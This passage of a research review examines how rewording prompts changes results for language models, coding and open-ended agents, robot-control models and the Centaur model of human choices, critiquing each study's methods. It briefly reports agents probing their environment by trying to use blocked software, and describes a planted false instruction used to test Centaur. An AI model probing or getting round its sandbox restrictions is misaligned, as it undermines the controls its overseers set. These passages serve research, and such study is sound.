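|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

If the right-hand side were close to zero, the model would have to give the answer almost the same probability after either prompt. A model could achieve this by moving the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning closer together as it processes them. In an image classifier that Liu and Chu trained, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the layers, but in the language models the prompts moved apart. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the distance between hidden states grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last.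 The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to compensate, so the upper limit rose.

A high upper limit doesn't mean that the difference in probability will be large. Suppose that the hidden state has only two numbers, and that g = (0.1, 0) and h₁ − h₀ = (0, 70). The limit is 0.1 × 70 = 7, but the predicted difference is zero, because the rewording changed only the number that has no effect on the answer. The approximation is also least reliable when the states are far apart, which is when the limit is highest.

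The contrast with the image classifier is also weaker than it looks. For the classifier, Liu and Chu rescaled every hidden state to a length of one, so no distance could exceed 2. They can't have done this for the language model if the distance reached 70. Hidden states in language models tend to get longer from layer to layer, which would increase the distance between them even if the angle stayed the same.

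Two other results support the account. Within each family of models, those with a higher average limit also tended to be more sensitive by an existing measure. Sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to be identical at a chosen layer. The fall is unsurprising, since making the states identical removes much of what could make the outputs differ, but it confirms that the effect of wording passes through these states.

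Liu and Chu also found that typos moved the hidden state of Qwen1.5-4B furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and that paraphrases moved it least. Their explanation is that models read words in fragments, and a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar fragments. This order broadly matches the accuracy losses in *Brittlebench*. Rearranging a template moved the hidden state further than replacing one word with a synonym. Kostić and colleagues found the opposite for accuracy, but they replaced many words in each question.

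All eleven models in the study have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and some date from 2019, so the account may not hold for much larger ones. If it does, training on one description of an experiment might not improve the answers to another, because, Liu and Chu argue, a model that keeps equivalent prompts apart has to learn each one separately.

### Effects that keep their direction but change in size

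Whether a finding survives rewording also depends on how precisely the researcher states it. For example, Weinberger and Hozez of the company PointFive studied AI agents that fix bugs in computer programs (*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, 2026). They kept the task description the same but added a request to develop several solutions, compare them and implement the best. In six open-weight models, this request multiplied the amount of reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4 without making the agents more successful.

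They then worded the request in four ways and tested each version on three models. Every version increased the amount of reasoning in every model, while control text of the same length had almost no effect. But the most concise version multiplied the amount of reasoning by 3.0 on average, and the wordiest by 6.7. Moving the request from the start of the prompt to the end had a smaller effect, reducing the multiple from 5.2 to 4.3.

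If the wordy version had been the original and the concise one the rewording, the claim that such a request increases reasoning would still have held. But the extra reasoning would have fallen from 5.7 to 2.0 times the baseline amount, or 35% of the original effect. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because a wordier request can also ask for more work. Weinberger and Hozez also reworded the added request rather than the task, so their test is more like rewording an optimised prompt than rewording an experiment.

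Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, found a similar split when they studied what agents do without clear instructions. They gave ten models access to folders of invented public-service records, such as proposals for a city budget, with prompts as open as "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 97% of these runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19%. A later prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", gave similar results. Among the nine models that ran under both kinds of prompt, agents read the records in 90% of runs with the new prompt and produced something in 19%, compared with 97% and 17% before. The agreement is more impressive because the new prompt differs slightly in meaning from the others.

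Another of their results is less secure. Agents sometimes tested the limits of their environment, mostly by trying to use blocked software. They did so in 0.87 turns per run in a nearly empty folder and 0.34 turns in a folder of records, about 60% fewer. Kozachek and Srivastava report that the general types of outcome and the direction of their comparisons hold under other wordings, but that the 60% figure and the rates for individual models depend on the exact prompts.

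Similarly, an optimised mixture of prompts might beat the baseline on every rewording and still lose most of its gain on some of them. That result could satisfy someone who only wants to know whether level-k reasoning helps to predict people's choices, but not someone who needs accurate forecasts of those choices.

### Larger and newer models

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models vary less with wording, so a tester can't count on avoiding much of the problem by choosing a large one. In Romanou and colleagues' results, padding reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by twice as much as Llama-3.1-70B's, but it also reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy by twice as much as that of the smaller Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 did worse on paraphrases than any of the open-weight models.

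Kostić and colleagues found that whether larger models were less sensitive to wording depended on the task. When words were replaced with synonyms, larger models' scores fell less in reading comprehension (the correlation between size and loss was −0.47) and on the clinical test (−0.67), but fell more on MMLU (0.84). The MMLU correlation is misleading because the weakest models' scores had almost no room to fall. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing among four options would achieve, and lost only 0.9 points. The fifteen stronger models all lost similar amounts.

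Çelebi and Penczynski found a clearer advantage for larger models, at least for changes of layout. Together, these studies suggest that size often helps a little, particularly on tasks where small models struggle to follow the instructions, but there are too many exceptions to rely on size.

Comparing older and newer models is harder, because newer ones usually differ in size and training as well. Llama-3.1-70B and the newer Llama-3.3-70B differ in training but not in size. The newer model lost less accuracy from padding (6.7 points against 10.5) and from added context (1.9 against 5.3), but slightly more from damaged words and paraphrases. The newest model in any of these accuracy comparisons, GPT 5.4, dates from March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

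A newer model can also seem more sensitive to wording only because its baseline has changed. When Weinberger and Hozez repeated their experiment on Kimi-K3, the request for several solutions multiplied the length of its reasoning by 16.6, far more than in the older models. But Kimi-K3 normally wrote very little reasoning on these tasks, a median of 55 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 195 and 351 for two models of the previous generation. The request added no more tokens of reasoning than it had in the older models. Testers therefore have to measure sensitivity again when they move to a new model.

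## Trained agents and predictors on reworded tasks

Aissi and colleagues ran experiments that help separate overfitting from ordinary prompt sensitivity. They trained agents by reinforcement learning on one wording, then tested both trained and untrained agents on other wordings. Their models are now mainly of historical interest. The main results come from two versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 78 million and 780 million parameters, and GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion.

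### One household task in five wordings

In the household environment that Aissi and colleagues used, the agent has to put a few objects where they belong. In their grid world, it uses six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up", to reach a goal such as a purple box. The researchers wrote five formulations:

| Formulation | Presentation |
|---|---|
| P0 | labelled lines giving the possible actions, goal, observation and inventory |
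| P1 | the same lines in a different order |
| P2 | each part between opening and closing tags |
| P3 | continuous prose |
| P4 | new labels, a new order and an introduction; never used in training |

The researchers trained each agent for 500,000 steps with each of five random seeds. After training on P0 alone, both Flan-T5 agents completed over 90% of the household tasks with P0, compared with at most 45% before training. With P3, their success rate fell by around 30 percentage points. In the grid world, success fell similarly from P0 to P2. Larger models had the same problem. Llama 7B completed 90% of the household tasks with P0 but only 72%, 75% and 79% with P1, P2 and P3. The agents also became less efficient. With P2, for example, the 780-million-parameter agent went back and forth between two actions four times before continuing to the goal.

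These drops count as prompt overfitting, but the agents kept much of what they had learned. Before training, the 780-million-parameter model completed 38% of the household tasks and did about equally well with all four wordings. After training on P0, it averaged 83% across the four. If it succeeded between 90% and 100% of the time with P0, it must have averaged 77% to 81% with the other three, so its gain with those wordings was roughly 60% to 80% of its gain with P0. Less of the gain carried over in the grid world, where the average across the four wordings rose only from 41% to 63%.

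P3 adds information as well as rewording P0. It states that many things in the house are out of place and should go back where they belong, while P0 gives only a goal such as "clean the Kitchen". But the untrained 780-million-parameter model did about as well with P3 as with P0, so the extra text did not in itself make the task harder.

To find out why the agents depended on wording, Aissi and colleagues measured the similarity between the agents' hidden states, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. In the smallest model, the states for different situations in the same wording had an average similarity of 0.99, while those for the same situation in different wordings averaged 0.38. They conclude that the models capture more about the wording than about the content. However, the figures were almost identical before training, so training on P0 did not cause this pattern, and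 the pattern alone can't explain the overfitting.

They also estimated how strongly each part of the prompt affected the agent's preferred action. After training on P0, the smallest agent relied more on the goal than on the list of possible actions when given P0, but this balance changed with the other wordings. It therefore had not learned a single way of using the information. The balance also varied across wordings before training, so this variation too is partly ordinary prompt sensitivity.

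### Training on several wordings

An obvious remedy is to train on all four wordings, choosing one at random for each attempt. Aissi and colleagues compared this with a *contrastive loss*, an extra penalty that pulls together the model's representations of the same situation in different wordings. Let zᵢ(s) be the representation of situation s in wording i, and let s′ be a different situation. The penalty is

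max(Δ(zᵢ(s), zⱼ(s)) − Δ(zᵢ(s), zᵢ(s′)) + 1, 0),

where Δ is the squared distance. If the same situation in two wordings is at a distance of 5, and two situations in one wording are at a distance of 2, the penalty is 4. It disappears once the first distance is smaller than the second by at least 1. The agent still earns its rewards only on P0, but the penalty uses P0 to P3.

The table gives the percentage of household tasks that the two Flan-T5 agents completed.

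| Training | 78M, P0–P3 | 78M, P4 | 780M, P0–P3 | 780M, P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | | 38 | |
| P0 only | 80 | | 83 | |
| P0 to P3 | 88 | 77 | 87 | 80 |
| P0 with contrastive loss | 94 | 92 | 89 | 86 |

Agents trained on four wordings, P0 to P3, still partly overfitted to those wordings. They did about equally well on all four, but with P4, which they had never seen, the smaller agent did 11 points worse than its average on the other wordings and the larger one 7 points worse. Testing only on P0 to P3 would have missed this, so success has to be measured on held-out wordings. The same applies to the contrastive loss, since its penalty also uses P1 to P3.

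The agents trained with the contrastive loss lost only 2 or 3 points on P4. They also learned more about the environment. The untrained model correctly counted the objects in a described scene 9% of the time, compared with 13% after training on P0, 25% after training on four wordings and 52% after training with the contrastive loss.

The evidence for the contrastive loss is limited. P4 is a single wording, and its introduction repeats sentences from P3. Aissi and colleagues give P4 results only for the two remedies, so there is no baseline for calculating a retained gain. In the grid world, the 780-million-parameter agent did slightly worse with the contrastive loss than with four wordings (82% against 85%), and GPT-Neo still did worse on P3 than on the other wordings.

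### Agents that learn a label

Swapping two labels can be enough to show what an agent has learned. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt shows a payoff table but never names the game or mentions cooperation. It calls cooperating "action1" and defecting "action2". Some agents earned rewards for their own points and others for following a moral principle. For example, the "Utilitarian" agent's reward was the two players' combined points.

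The agents behaved in much the same way when the labels became "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting. But their behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the original labels, so that "action1" meant defecting, although the payoff table still contained all the information the agents needed. Tennant and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned a meaning for each label and could not reverse it. Cooperating still had the lower number in the test with new labels, though, so an agent that had learned to choose the lower number would pass that test and fail the one with swapped labels.

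In another test, the prompts used the original labels but had no payoff table. The agents often made the same pattern of choices as in the prisoner's dilemma, especially if the prompt mentioned a game or another player's last action. Without payoffs, they could not have been applying a strategy based on them.

Tennant and colleagues also tried four structural variants of the game. The Utilitarian agent nearly always cooperated, even in a variant where defecting would have produced more total points. It had apparently learned to cooperate, or to choose a certain label, rather than to maximise the combined payoff. The agents that lost points for defecting against a cooperator did better, since they rarely did this in any of the games.

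*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test scenarios in this experiment are too similar to prove that the agents generalise. In *Pedagogical Games*, where training and test differ more, agents trained only on numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated text environments. That improvement can hardly come from a memorised label or payoff table. However, it occurred only after training on repeated public-goods games, not on two-player games, the type that Tennant and colleagues used.

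### Robots that depend on one word

Much more recent models can depend just as heavily on wording. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) tested two robot-control models, π0 and π0.5, in simulation. Both turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. π0.5 succeeded every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". When told to put a purple eggplant on a sponge, π0 succeeded 69% of the time, but only 8% when the instruction left out the word "purple".

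These examples are extreme because Watts and Cui searched for pairs of instructions with large gaps. They also did not correct for the number of comparisons, and would expect about 21 of the 426 pairs they tried on π0.5 to differ significantly by chance.

The developers of π0.5 had fine-tuned it on some of the test tasks, and comparing these with the rest is more informative. On the fine-tuned tasks, 44% of pairs differed significantly and by at least 18 points, compared with 5% on the others, which is about what chance would produce. Convoluted rewordings reduced success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuned tasks, but only from 52% to 48% on the others. This suggests that fine-tuning made the model depend on particular wordings.

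Another possible reason wording mattered so little on the unfamiliar tasks is that the model largely ignored the instructions. A model that does not use the text at all will pass any rewording test. Watts and Cui cite an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, in which robots did as well with paraphrased and even nonsensical instructions as with the originals, because they were repeating memorised movements.

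Watts and Cui also searched for the best wording of each task. They had a language model propose 16 rewordings, gave it the success rate of each and had it propose 16 more, for three rounds in total. They then retested the best wording, partly on arrangements of objects that the search had not used, and found the same improvement. With the standard instructions, π0 did 21 points worse on tasks that named objects missing from its training instructions than on other tasks. With the best wordings, the gap was 3 points. The robot could evidently perform many of the unfamiliar tasks that it failed when given the standard instructions.

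The version of π0 in these tests had already trained on several rewordings of each task. Watts and Cui estimate that this training raised success on naturally worded requests by a relative 20%. Yet changing one word could still move success by up to 61 points, and the direction could depend on the task. Adding "purple" to the description of the eggplant raised success by 61 points on one task and reduced it by 30 on another.

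Instead of retraining the robot, Watts and Cui had a language model study which phrasings succeeded and write 10 to 20 rules, such as never changing "plate" to "dish". A second language model used the rules to rewrite each instruction before the robot moved. The rules are an automatically optimised prompt. To test them on held-out wordings, the researchers asked volunteers to watch videos of 12 tasks that had played no part in writing the rules and word their own requests, 363 in all. The robot succeeded on 23% of attempts with the original requests, and rewriting them with the rules raised this by about 5 percentage points. Some of that gain came from rewriting alone, since the robot did only 6% to 11% better, in relative terms, with the rules than when the same language models rewrote the requests without them.

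### Rewording the hints used in training

Researchers can also reword the text that guides training and then train again. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-70B to answer questions using databases and other tools. One copy of the model worked with written hints in its prompt, and a second copy learned to imitate it without seeing the hints. One hint was to print the final answer and check it before ending the task.

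The researchers then had Llama rephrase the hints and repeated the first round of training. The new agent succeeded on 91.9% of test tasks, compared with 91.8% for the original. Across six groups of tasks, the largest change was 2.3 points.

This was a refitting test, and it shows that the training method does not depend on the exact wording of the hints. The wording of the questions stayed the same, so the test can't show whether the finished agent depends on it. The result is not very surprising, because the second copy learns from what the first does, and the first only has to understand the hints.

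A separate experiment by Alakuijala and colleagues shows why such results need a baseline. The fully trained agent succeeded on 97.9% of test questions when it had trained on the same question templates, but on just under 87% when the templates were new. Untrained Llama, with all the hints in its prompt, also fell, from 88.4% to 74.7%. The new questions were harder for both, and the trained agent's lead did not obviously shrink, so its drop alone is not good evidence of overfitting. The new templates also asked different questions, so the experiment did not test wording alone.

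### Exam questions that models may have seen

A model can also be optimised on a particular wording unintentionally. If its training text included questions from a public benchmark, its score on that benchmark may partly reflect memory of those questions. Some researchers therefore reword benchmarks to see whether scores fall.

In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) gave two 7-billion-parameter models about 300 questions from each of two school science tests. Each model answered questions that the other had reworded, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. But the automatic checks confirmed only that a rewording differed from the original and was not too short, and Navarro Carranza found that some rewordings had added or lost information. Navarro Carranza also did not check whether the questions appeared in the models' training data.

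Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, applied the same idea to 32 models and the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU. They count the questions a model gets right only in the original wording (b) and those it gets right only in the new wording (c), and calculate

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

If b is larger than c and χ² exceeds 3.84, the usual 5% threshold, they classify the model as overfit. With b = 600 and c = 400, for example, χ² is 40. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the rewordings, this test classified 22 of the 27 open-weight models and all five GPT models as overfit. The losses were small, averaging 2.15% of correct answers for the open-weight models. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 88.4%.

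A lower score on the rewordings doesn't prove memorisation, because faulty rewordings could also cause it. Cohen-Inger and colleagues had a model check every rewording, corrected the 1–2% that failed and inspected about a fifth of the questions by hand. Even so, one of their examples of overfitting is a maths question whose new version leaves out "the reciprocal of", which changes the equation.

They also found that more accurate models tended to lose more, which they interpret as deeper reliance on the benchmark's phrasing. As in Kostić and colleagues' MMLU results, weak models have little accuracy to lose, so faulty rewordings would produce the same pattern. If 4% of the questions became unanswerable and every model guessed among four options on those, a model that originally scored 90% would lose 2.9% of its correct answers, and one that scored 28% would lose 0.4%.

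Their results on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, are also evidence against memorisation as the main explanation. They argue that GPQA is too new and too hard for models to have memorised much of it. Yet Gemma 7B's accuracy fell from 46.5% to 41.6% when GPT-4o-mini reworded the questions, a larger fall than on MMLU. This version of GPQA has only 546 questions, so the figures are less precise, but the fall suggests that rewording can lower scores considerably even when a model has not memorised the questions.

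A better test would include a control set of new questions that no model could have seen, written in the benchmark's style. The researcher would reword the public questions and the new ones in the same way. If models lost 5 points on the public questions and 4 on the new ones, at most about 1 point would be evidence of memorisation.

### Predicting which research idea will work

A similar problem arises with predictors of experimental results, because they learn from descriptions of experiments and have to judge new ones. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published AI research to predict which idea in a pair does better on a set of benchmarks. A pair might be two ways of getting round a model's safety training. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on 1,585 newer pairs from 51.9%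 to 77%.

Wen and colleagues asked about every pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. The score therefore already includes a test of one change in presentation. Random guessing would score only 25% under this rule, so part of the improvement may come from more consistent answers.

They then looked for signs that the predictor was relying on superficial features. In one test, they added the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI, to the descriptions of the losing ideas, and accuracy held up. In another, a language model suggested features that might distinguish the ideas the predictor picked, such as being more mathematical or more specialised. For each of 289 features, the researchers compared accuracy on pairs where the winning idea had more of the feature with accuracy on pairs where it did not. The averages were 81.3% and 68.5%. This gap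 doesn't prove that the predictor used a shortcut, since it may be harder to recognise that a sophisticated idea will fail.

Most of these tests sort the existing descriptions into groups without changing the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the descriptions for both training and testing, in a standard format. If the predictor had learned something about how Sonnet describes successful ideas, it could still do well in every group. A frozen test would have other people or another model describe the same ideas, again without mentioning the results. The same test would also suit the 8-billion-parameter predictors in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which learned from 11,488 pairs of ideas taken from papers linked to 724 benchmark leaderboards.

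Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out reliance on misleading features. They also tested their predictor on unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen, and it was correct on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). But these descriptions were in the same standard format. With so few pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points, so the result is compatible with the original 77% and with a predictor that is right half the time.

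## Models of human participants under changed instructions

Standard formats are also central to a dispute about Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) reported that Centaur could predict people's choices even in experiments with new stories and new rules. Critics removed the instructions from the transcripts given to Centaur and found that it often still beat established psychological models. They suspect that it predicts a participant's next choice mainly from the previous ones.

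### Magic carpets and a third option

Binz and colleagues used the two-step task to test a new cover story. In the Psych-101 version, the participant takes one of two spaceships, arrives at one of two planets and asks one of two aliens there for treasure. Psychologists use the task to distinguish people who repeat choices that were rewarded from people who plan ahead using their knowledge of where each spaceship goes. Another research group had run the task with magic carpets, a story that does not appear in Psych-101.

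The second test changed the rules by using Maggie's farm, a game with three options, whereas the horizon task, the most similar experiment in the training data, has two. The third test used problems based on the Law School Admission Test, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of Psych-101.

The table gives the average negative log probability of people's responses, so lower is better. The cognitive models are conventional psychological models of each task.

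| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure (Maggie's farm) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Binz and colleagues found that Centaur also did better than Llama on six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games, although the difference was not significant on one of them, a long sequential decision task.

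Llama is a more informative comparison for the new experiments than the cognitive models are. The cognitive models kept the parameters that best fitted the most similar experiment in Psych-101, and the model for Maggie's farm did little better than random guessing among three options, which would score 1.10.

The magic-carpet test is close to a frozen test of rewording. The choices came from people who had played with carpets, so the test also avoids the problem that people may react to a new story. Centaur's gain over Llama was 0.12, which means it gave people's choices about 1.13 times as much probability as Llama did. The average gain for new participants in familiar experiments was 0.14. A proper retained gain would use the gain on the spaceship version alone, but most of the benefit of fine-tuning evidently did not depend on the word "spaceship". However, the test covers only one new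 story, and the participants and research group changed too.

A more serious limitation is that Centaur reads all of a participant's earlier choices before it predicts the next one. If it had learned only that people tend to repeat their choices, that would help it as much with the carpet story as with the spaceship story, because changing the story doesn't change the sequence of choices. The test therefore can't show whether Centaur has learned a strategy for the two-step task or a habit that people show in many tasks.

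Two checks by Binz and colleagues, one on choices between gambles and one on choices between money sooner and money later, suggest that this matters. Given whole transcripts, Centaur exceeded the *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the best prediction possible given the randomness in people's answers. Binz and colleagues explain that Centaur can pick up patterns across a participant's choices, which the standard estimate ignores. When Centaur had to predict each choice separately, it only matched the cognitive models, so its advantage over them on these two datasets came from the rest of the transcript.

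### Taking the instructions away

Xie and Zhu (2025) were the first to argue that Centaur relies on such patterns, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They separated the task information from the choice history. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the text described no task, but underperformed on other tasks when they removed the choice history. They conclude that Centaur may have learned a shortcut that does not depend on the task.

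*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) extends this work using the four tasks on which Centaur had captured human behaviour best. In one of them, the participant learns which trees grow well in two gardens. Under the instructions, pressing I plants a tree and pressing J rejects it. Each later line describes a tree by its leafiness and branchiness, then gives the participant's choice and the points it earned.

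Liu and Ding tested three altered versions of the transcripts. The first left out the instructions but kept the lines describing each trial. The second kept only the participant's choices. The third kept the trial lines but replaced the original instructions with a false instruction that began "You must always output the character J". This instruction applied whenever the marker before a choice appeared, and it took precedence over everything else in the text. A model that obeyed it would predict J every time and so match people's choices badly.

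Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the false instruction. Given only past choices, it beat them on two. But in all three conditions, it did significantly worse on every task than with the original text. Liu and Ding acknowledge that Centaur is therefore sensitive to context, but conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They don't reject fine-tuning on human choices as a method.

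The results without instructions are the easiest to explain in another way, because the trial lines contain much of the same information as the instructions. In one line of the gardening task, for example, the participant pressed J, received nothing and would have earned 50 points by planting the tree. A reader could work out most of the rules from a few such lines. Liu and Ding added the false instruction because they were aware of this.

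But ignoring the false instruction may be the right response for a model like Centaur. It was trained to predict what participants did, and the transcript soon shows a participant pressing I as well as J. A good predictor would then stop predicting J every time. The first choice in each transcript would be a fairer test, because nothing has yet contradicted the instruction, but Liu and Ding report only overall results.

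The cognitive models are also easier to beat than they might seem. The supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* gives the formulas for three of the four tasks, and none includes a tendency to repeat or alternate choices. These models learn from the feedback a participant receives, but they use the same parameters for everyone. A program given only the key presses could therefore beat the gardening model by detecting that one person accepts nearly every tree. This would show that the cognitive model is missing something, but not that Centaur ignores the task.

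Untuned Llama would again be a better baseline, but Liu and Ding compared Centaur's scores on the altered versions only with Llama's scores on the original text. Centaur did better than Llama on two of the four tasks, both without instructions and with the false instruction. On the other two, it no longer had a clear advantage. Nobody can calculate Centaur's retained gain from these figures, because Llama would probably have done worse on the altered transcripts too.

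Oh and Gobet ran a wider test. Several of their smaller models predicted new participants as well as their reproduction of Centaur did. The strongest form of the shortcut hypothesis is that past choices contain all the available information about the next choice. A weaker form is that models use the repeated layout of the trial lines to find the choices, without using the lines' meaning. To test both forms, Oh and Gobet replaced what participants saw and their feedback with generic text, but kept the choices and layout. Averaged over 27 experiments, this made the models' predictions worse than chance.

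This is strong evidence that choice history is not sufficient in general. It doesn't contradict Liu and Ding, who chose the four tasks where Centaur did best, because past choices may be unusually informative in those tasks. Oh and Gobet also found that shuffling the trials made no difference in an experiment with independent trials but hurt predictions in one where earlier responses determined what came next. A model that relied on one crude pattern everywhere would be unlikely to show this difference.

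The fall below chance, however, probably overstates how much the models depend on the missing details. A model with no useful information could still match chance by giving every option the same probability. To do worse, it has to make confident predictions that are wrong. The generic text therefore seems to have pushed the models towards wrong answers as well as removing information.

### What past choices can reveal

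Using past choices to predict the next one is legitimate in itself. Someone who has taken the safe gamble nine times in a row is probably cautious, and a psychologist predicting the tenth choice would use that information too. Past choices can also reveal a lot about rewards that are missing from the model's input. A participant who keeps returning to one slot machine has probably been winning on it, and a sudden switch suggests that it has stopped paying.

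Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, measured this with simulated players whose decision rule was known. They play four slot machines with payouts that drift over 200 rounds. After receiving a reward r from a machine, a player updates its estimated value Q to

Q + α(r − Q),

where α is the player's learning rate. In the simplest version, the player chooses the machine with the highest estimate 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. Only rewards influence these players. In other versions, they also have a tendency to repeat or avoid their last choice.

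Xie fine-tuned Centaur's base model twice, once on transcripts with the rewards and once on transcripts without them. On new players who followed only rewards, the first version scored 0.392 and the second 0.475, while random guessing would score 1.386. The version that never saw a reward therefore achieved about 92% of the other's improvement over guessing, even though the players' choices depended on rewards. Smaller networks trained without rewards also did well, and all of them beat simple summaries such as how often players repeat a choice. Xie could not establish whether they had inferred the rewards or found some other regularity.

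A second experiment is less favourable to Centaur. Xie took the models trained with rewards and, without retraining them, replaced each player's rewards with another player's while leaving the choices unchanged. The players had followed only rewards, and the score of their true decision rule got worse by 2.067. The fine-tuned Llama's score got worse by only 0.194, and the scores of two smaller networks by 0.084 and 0.458. The models that predicted the players well therefore responded only weakly to false rewards.

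So a model trained in Centaur's way can predict people accurately without having learned their decision rule, which supports part of the critics' case. It also means that a small loss after removing some information reflects the model and is weak evidence of whether the people used that information. However, these findings come from simulated players and a single fine-tuning run, and the models ranked differently in a second task.

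Past choices are least useful for predicting what a participant will do next when the situation has just changed. There are none to draw on for the first choice, and they can mislead when a machine that used to pay well stops doing so. Predictions at these points depend more on the task description, so scoring them separately would make the dispute easier to settle.

### Letting Centaur make the choices

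Another way to remove the help of a person's past choices is to have Centaur play the experiment itself, so that its input contains its own earlier choices instead. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) did this in a task where the better option changes partway through. In some runs, Centaur never adapted to the change. On the horizon task, which was in its training data, it predicted people about as well as a specialised model but was again less convincing when it played.

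The same study used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in the training data. Participants have to work out from feedback how to sort cards, and the correct rule changes without warning. Here the specialised model was better than Centaur at prediction as well as simulation, and Centaur kept using old rules much more often than people do.

Binz and colleagues had reported better results from their own simulations. On the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, against 52.78 for people, and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. On the two-step task, its runs showed a mixture of planning and simple repetition similar to people's. The two accounts of the horizon task may be compatible, because players can earn similar amounts through different sequences of choices.

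Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question what a good fit means. They gave other language models information about the structure of the two-step task, without training them on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues call inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like output an "ascription fallacy".

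Their result raises doubts about the baseline, though it doesn't show that Centaur uses a shortcut. If explaining the task can achieve much of what fine-tuning achieves, part of Centaur's gain over Llama may come from information that a better prompt could have supplied.

Binz and colleagues do not appear to have replied to their critics in print. The best available answers are the simulations and magic-carpet test in their original paper, along with Oh and Gobet's independent experiments.

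### Why deleting instructions is not rewording them

Deleting the instructions removes information, so even a model that had used them correctly might do worse. If it does equally well, it may have found the same information in the trial lines or inferred it from past choices. Rewording the instructions keeps all the information, so a model that used only their content should do no worse.

Deletion also makes the text look unfamiliar. Liu and Ding suggest that Centaur may have done better on the original transcripts partly because they resembled its training data. That would be overfitting to wording, but their experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of losing information.

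In the gardening task, the tester could replace the repeated trial line with a rewording such as "The next tree for the North garden scores 4 for leaves and 1 for branches. The participant turns it down by pressing J and earns nothing." The new line would also have to keep the points that the participant could have earned by planting the tree. The tester would need to reword the instructions too, then run both Centaur and Llama on the new transcripts. If Centaur lost much more accuracy than Llama, it would have learned something specific to the original phrasing.

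Such a test would be easier to run than most rewording tests of simulated participants. The participants never read these transcripts, which Binz and colleagues wrote afterwards, sometimes simplifying the original instructions. The existing human data would therefore remain valid as long as the new instructions described the task that the participants faced. The published critiques delete or replace text rather than reword it, so the magic-carpet experiment remains the closest thing to a rewording test of Centaur.

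### Rewriting famous studies

Well-known experiments raise the same problem as public benchmarks, since a language model's training data may include their results. Binz and colleagues checked whether Llama had memorised the text of their transcripts and found no evidence that it had, but a model could still have learned the findings of a famous study. Liu and colleagues, whose *HumanStudy-Bench* consists entirely of classic studies, used rewording to test whether simulated participants depended on findings learned in training.

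The descriptions of two studies were each rewritten in two ways. Paraphrasing changed the words and sentence structure but kept every name, quantity and response option. Anonymising replaced the names of people, places and institutions with general descriptions. Four models were run on the original and both rewritten versions of each study, with three random seeds per version, making 72 runs. The specification, sample size and temperature stayed the same.

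One study concerns people's tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional but not a helpful one. The other is the trust game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who can return some of it. Liu and colleagues chose these two studies because models did very well on the first and badly on the second. Each score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that the simulated and human data support the same conclusion.

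| Study | Original | Paraphrased | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 0.968 | 0.924 | 0.916 |
| Trust game | 0.352 | 0.321 | 0.345 |

The largest fall was 5.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues conclude that recognising particular wording does not explain the results. Their conclusion seems right for the side-effect study, where relying on memorised wording could have produced a much larger fall. The trust game is less informative because the models were already failing to reproduce the human results.

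The score can also hide changes in behaviour. If the human effect is beyond doubt, a test's score is approximately

Λ/(1 + Λ),

where Λ is how many times more probable the simulated data are if the effect exists than if it does not. A value of 1,000 gives a score of 0.999, and a value of 30 gives 0.968. A rewording could therefore weaken the evidence for an effect considerably while costing only 3 points. To reveal such a change, the researchers would also have to report how often the models gave each answer.

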